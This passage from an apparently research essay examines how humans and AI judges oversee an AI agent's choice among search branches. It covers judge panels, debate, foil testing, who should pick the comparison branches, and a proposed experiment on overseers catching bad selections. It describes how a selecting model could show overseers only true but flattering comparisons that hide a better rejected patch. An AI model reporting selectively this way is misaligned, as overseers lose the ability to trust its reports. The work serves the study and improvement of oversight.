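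Adding more copies of the same judge did not help either. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up after discussion 25.8% of the time, while one with the wrong answer gave it up 17.7% of the time. Being right did seem to make judges less likely to change their answers in panels of seven drawn from five models, where judges in the minority gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%.

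*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen. All four games worked less well as that system grew stronger.

An AI overseer can read far more raw branches than a person, but more branches can make its judgement worse. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that language models chose less accurately as the number of options grew, and that they favoured options near the start of the list. With 160 options, dividing them into groups or repeating the comparison in different orders raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Reasoning step by step also helped, but accuracy still fell sharply on long lists. Showing the overseer a few rivals may work better than showing it all of them. In an example from the previous section,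 an evaluator usually gave a wrong solution full marks when it was shown alone, but almost no marks when it was shown with three other solutions.

A monitor that can read the reasoning has more evidence, since Young found that words related to a misleading hint often appeared only in the reasoning. The monitor would still have to recognise that the hint had caused the answer, and many customers can't give the monitor the full reasoning.

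### Searches too large to follow

Even with full access, an overseer may not be able to follow the reasons for a good choice. Jan Kulveit argues this in the essay "Limits to Legibility" (2022), using DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as an example. AlphaGo chooses a move using trained judgement and a large search. Justifying the move in steps that a person could check would take much more computation than playing well does. A Go position often offers about 250 legal moves, so a full tree only four moves deep has nearly four billion lines of play. Overseers who accepted only the choices they could follow would have to reject some of the best ones.

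One reply is that the overseer can test one foil at a time. Chess players do this when they don't understand a computer's recommendation. They enter the move they would have preferred, see how the program answers it, and try again if they aren't satisfied. Each test produces a single line of play, which a person can follow even when the whole search tree is far too large.

Explanations of why a model rejected alternatives are better for exposing bad selections than for confirming good ones. An overseer needs to find only one better alternative to prove that a choice is not the best available, but would have to rule out every alternative to prove that it is. An overseer can therefore sometimes catch a bad selection without understanding most of the search.

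Testing foils has its own limits. The program shows that a move loses without giving a general reason, so the person has to work out what they misunderstood. One answer can also lead to many further questions. Testing is harder outside games like chess and Go, which have clear winners. A business plan, for example, may take years to succeed or fail. For the coding agent, testing B exposes the special case only if the overseer tries new inputs.

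### Who picks the foil

Testing one foil at a time helps only if someone picks the right one. Suppose the search finishes 16 patches, the chosen patch is bad, and one of the 15 rejected patches is better. If the overseer examines three rejected patches at random, they have a 20% chance of seeing the better one. If five of the rejected patches are better, the chance is

$$1 - \binom{10}{3}\Big/\binom{15}{3} \approx 74\%.$$

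Random choice therefore works well when the search dropped many good alternatives and badly when it dropped only one.

**The selecting model** has the most information about the branches but is the riskiest source of foils. In the running example, it could compare A only with C and report that C failed ten of its 16 rollouts and deletes a function that other programs need. Both statements are true, but they would make A look like a careful choice. This could happen without any intent to mislead, because a model whose evaluator overrates special cases may consider B too unimportant to mention.

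**The runner-up by score** is a better default, and here it would be B. But when many branches share a mistake, the runner-up will often repeat it. In the earlier three-numbers example, more than half of the solutions shared one wrong answer, so the closest rivals to a wrong choice could easily have had the same answer. Grouping the branches by final answer and showing one from each group avoids this.

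An opposing model wins only if the judge prefers the rejected branch it argues for, so it has a reason to look for the strongest one. It will have difficulty recognising that branch if it shares the selecting model's blind spots. It may also pick the branch that is easiest to argue for.

A program can pick foils without judging them. For code, it can run every finished patch on many new inputs and show the overseer the patches whose results differ from the chosen patch's. A and B would give different results on most inputs that trigger the fault. The overseer then only has to decide which result is right. This is harder for essays or strategies because nobody can compare their results so directly.

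The overseer can ask about alternatives that no branch contains, such as step D, but may not think of the one that matters. In the exercise experiment, the alternatives people came up with themselves didn't stop them from following wrong advice. An overseer who writes down their own approach before seeing the agent's answer at least has an alternative that the agent didn't influence. A second model that starts from the original problem can supply more.

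### A direct test

None of the experiments described here placed bad selections in a language-model search and compared what overseers caught with different displays. A test with the coding agent could do so. In each condition, programmers would see the problem and the chosen patch, along with the following:

| Condition | What the overseer sees besides the chosen patch |
|---|---|
| Answer only | Nothing |
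| Raw branches | All 15 rejected patches, in random order |
| Model's reasons | Three rejected patches picked by the selecting model, with its reasons for rejecting each |
| Opponent's case | Three rejected patches picked by another model, with its arguments for preferring each |
| Tested differences | Three rejected patches picked by a program, with new inputs on which they and the chosen patch give different results |

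The main comparisons are between the model's reasons and the first two conditions. If overseers do better with the model's reasons than with the answer alone, but no better than with the raw branches, the benefit probably came from seeing the alternatives, and the explanations added little. The last two conditions test whether a different source of foils works better.

To produce bad selections, the researchers can remove some of the agent's tests before the search, so that the agent chooses flawed patches through its normal procedure. They should not swap the chosen patch afterwards, because the model would then be explaining a choice it hadn't made, and some models readily justify such choices. The researchers would identify the bad selections with a complete set of hidden tests and an expert review. Every bad selection in the study must have at least one correct patch among those rejected.

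The test could use 64 problems, half with a bad selection, and show each participant eight with bad selections and eight with good ones. All conditions should use the same problems, because Mishra and colleagues found large differences between cars and almost none between people. Participants would accept or reject each selection. Those who reject one would also name a better patch or describe the flaw, to separate real catches from lucky guesses. The researchers should record $H$, $F$, the time taken and which patches people open.

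For the sample size, let $p$ be the expected catch rate, $m$ the number of bad selections each person sees, $\sigma$ the spread in ability between people and $\delta$ the smallest improvement worth detecting. The number of people per condition is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\left[\dfrac{p(1-p)}{m} + \sigma^2\right]}{\delta^2}.$$

With $p = 0.45$, $m = 8$, $\sigma = 0.15$, $\delta = 0.10$, $z_\alpha = 2.24$ (which allows for the two main comparisons) and $z_\beta = 0.84$, this gives about 102 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The claim also requires that false alarms do not increase. With 120 people per condition, or 600 in total, each comparison would have roughly an 80% chance of both detecting a real 10-point improvement in catches and showing that false alarms rise by less than 10 points. A stricter limit of 5 points would be preferable because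 most selections in practice are good, but it would require about 350 people per condition.

Half of the selections in this test are bad, which is more than most overseers would see in practice, and people who expect errors look harder for them. A follow-up should therefore repeat the most successful condition with one bad selection in ten.

The same materials would work for AI overseers, but this version needs more problems instead of more participants, because running a model repeatedly on 64 problems only shows how it handles those 64. If two displays lead the model to different verdicts on 30% of the bad selections, detecting a 10-point improvement would take about 280 bad selections, plus a similar number of good ones to measure false alarms. At least one of the AI overseers should come from a different developer than the selecting model, since a model from the same family may share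 the mistake that caused the bad selection.
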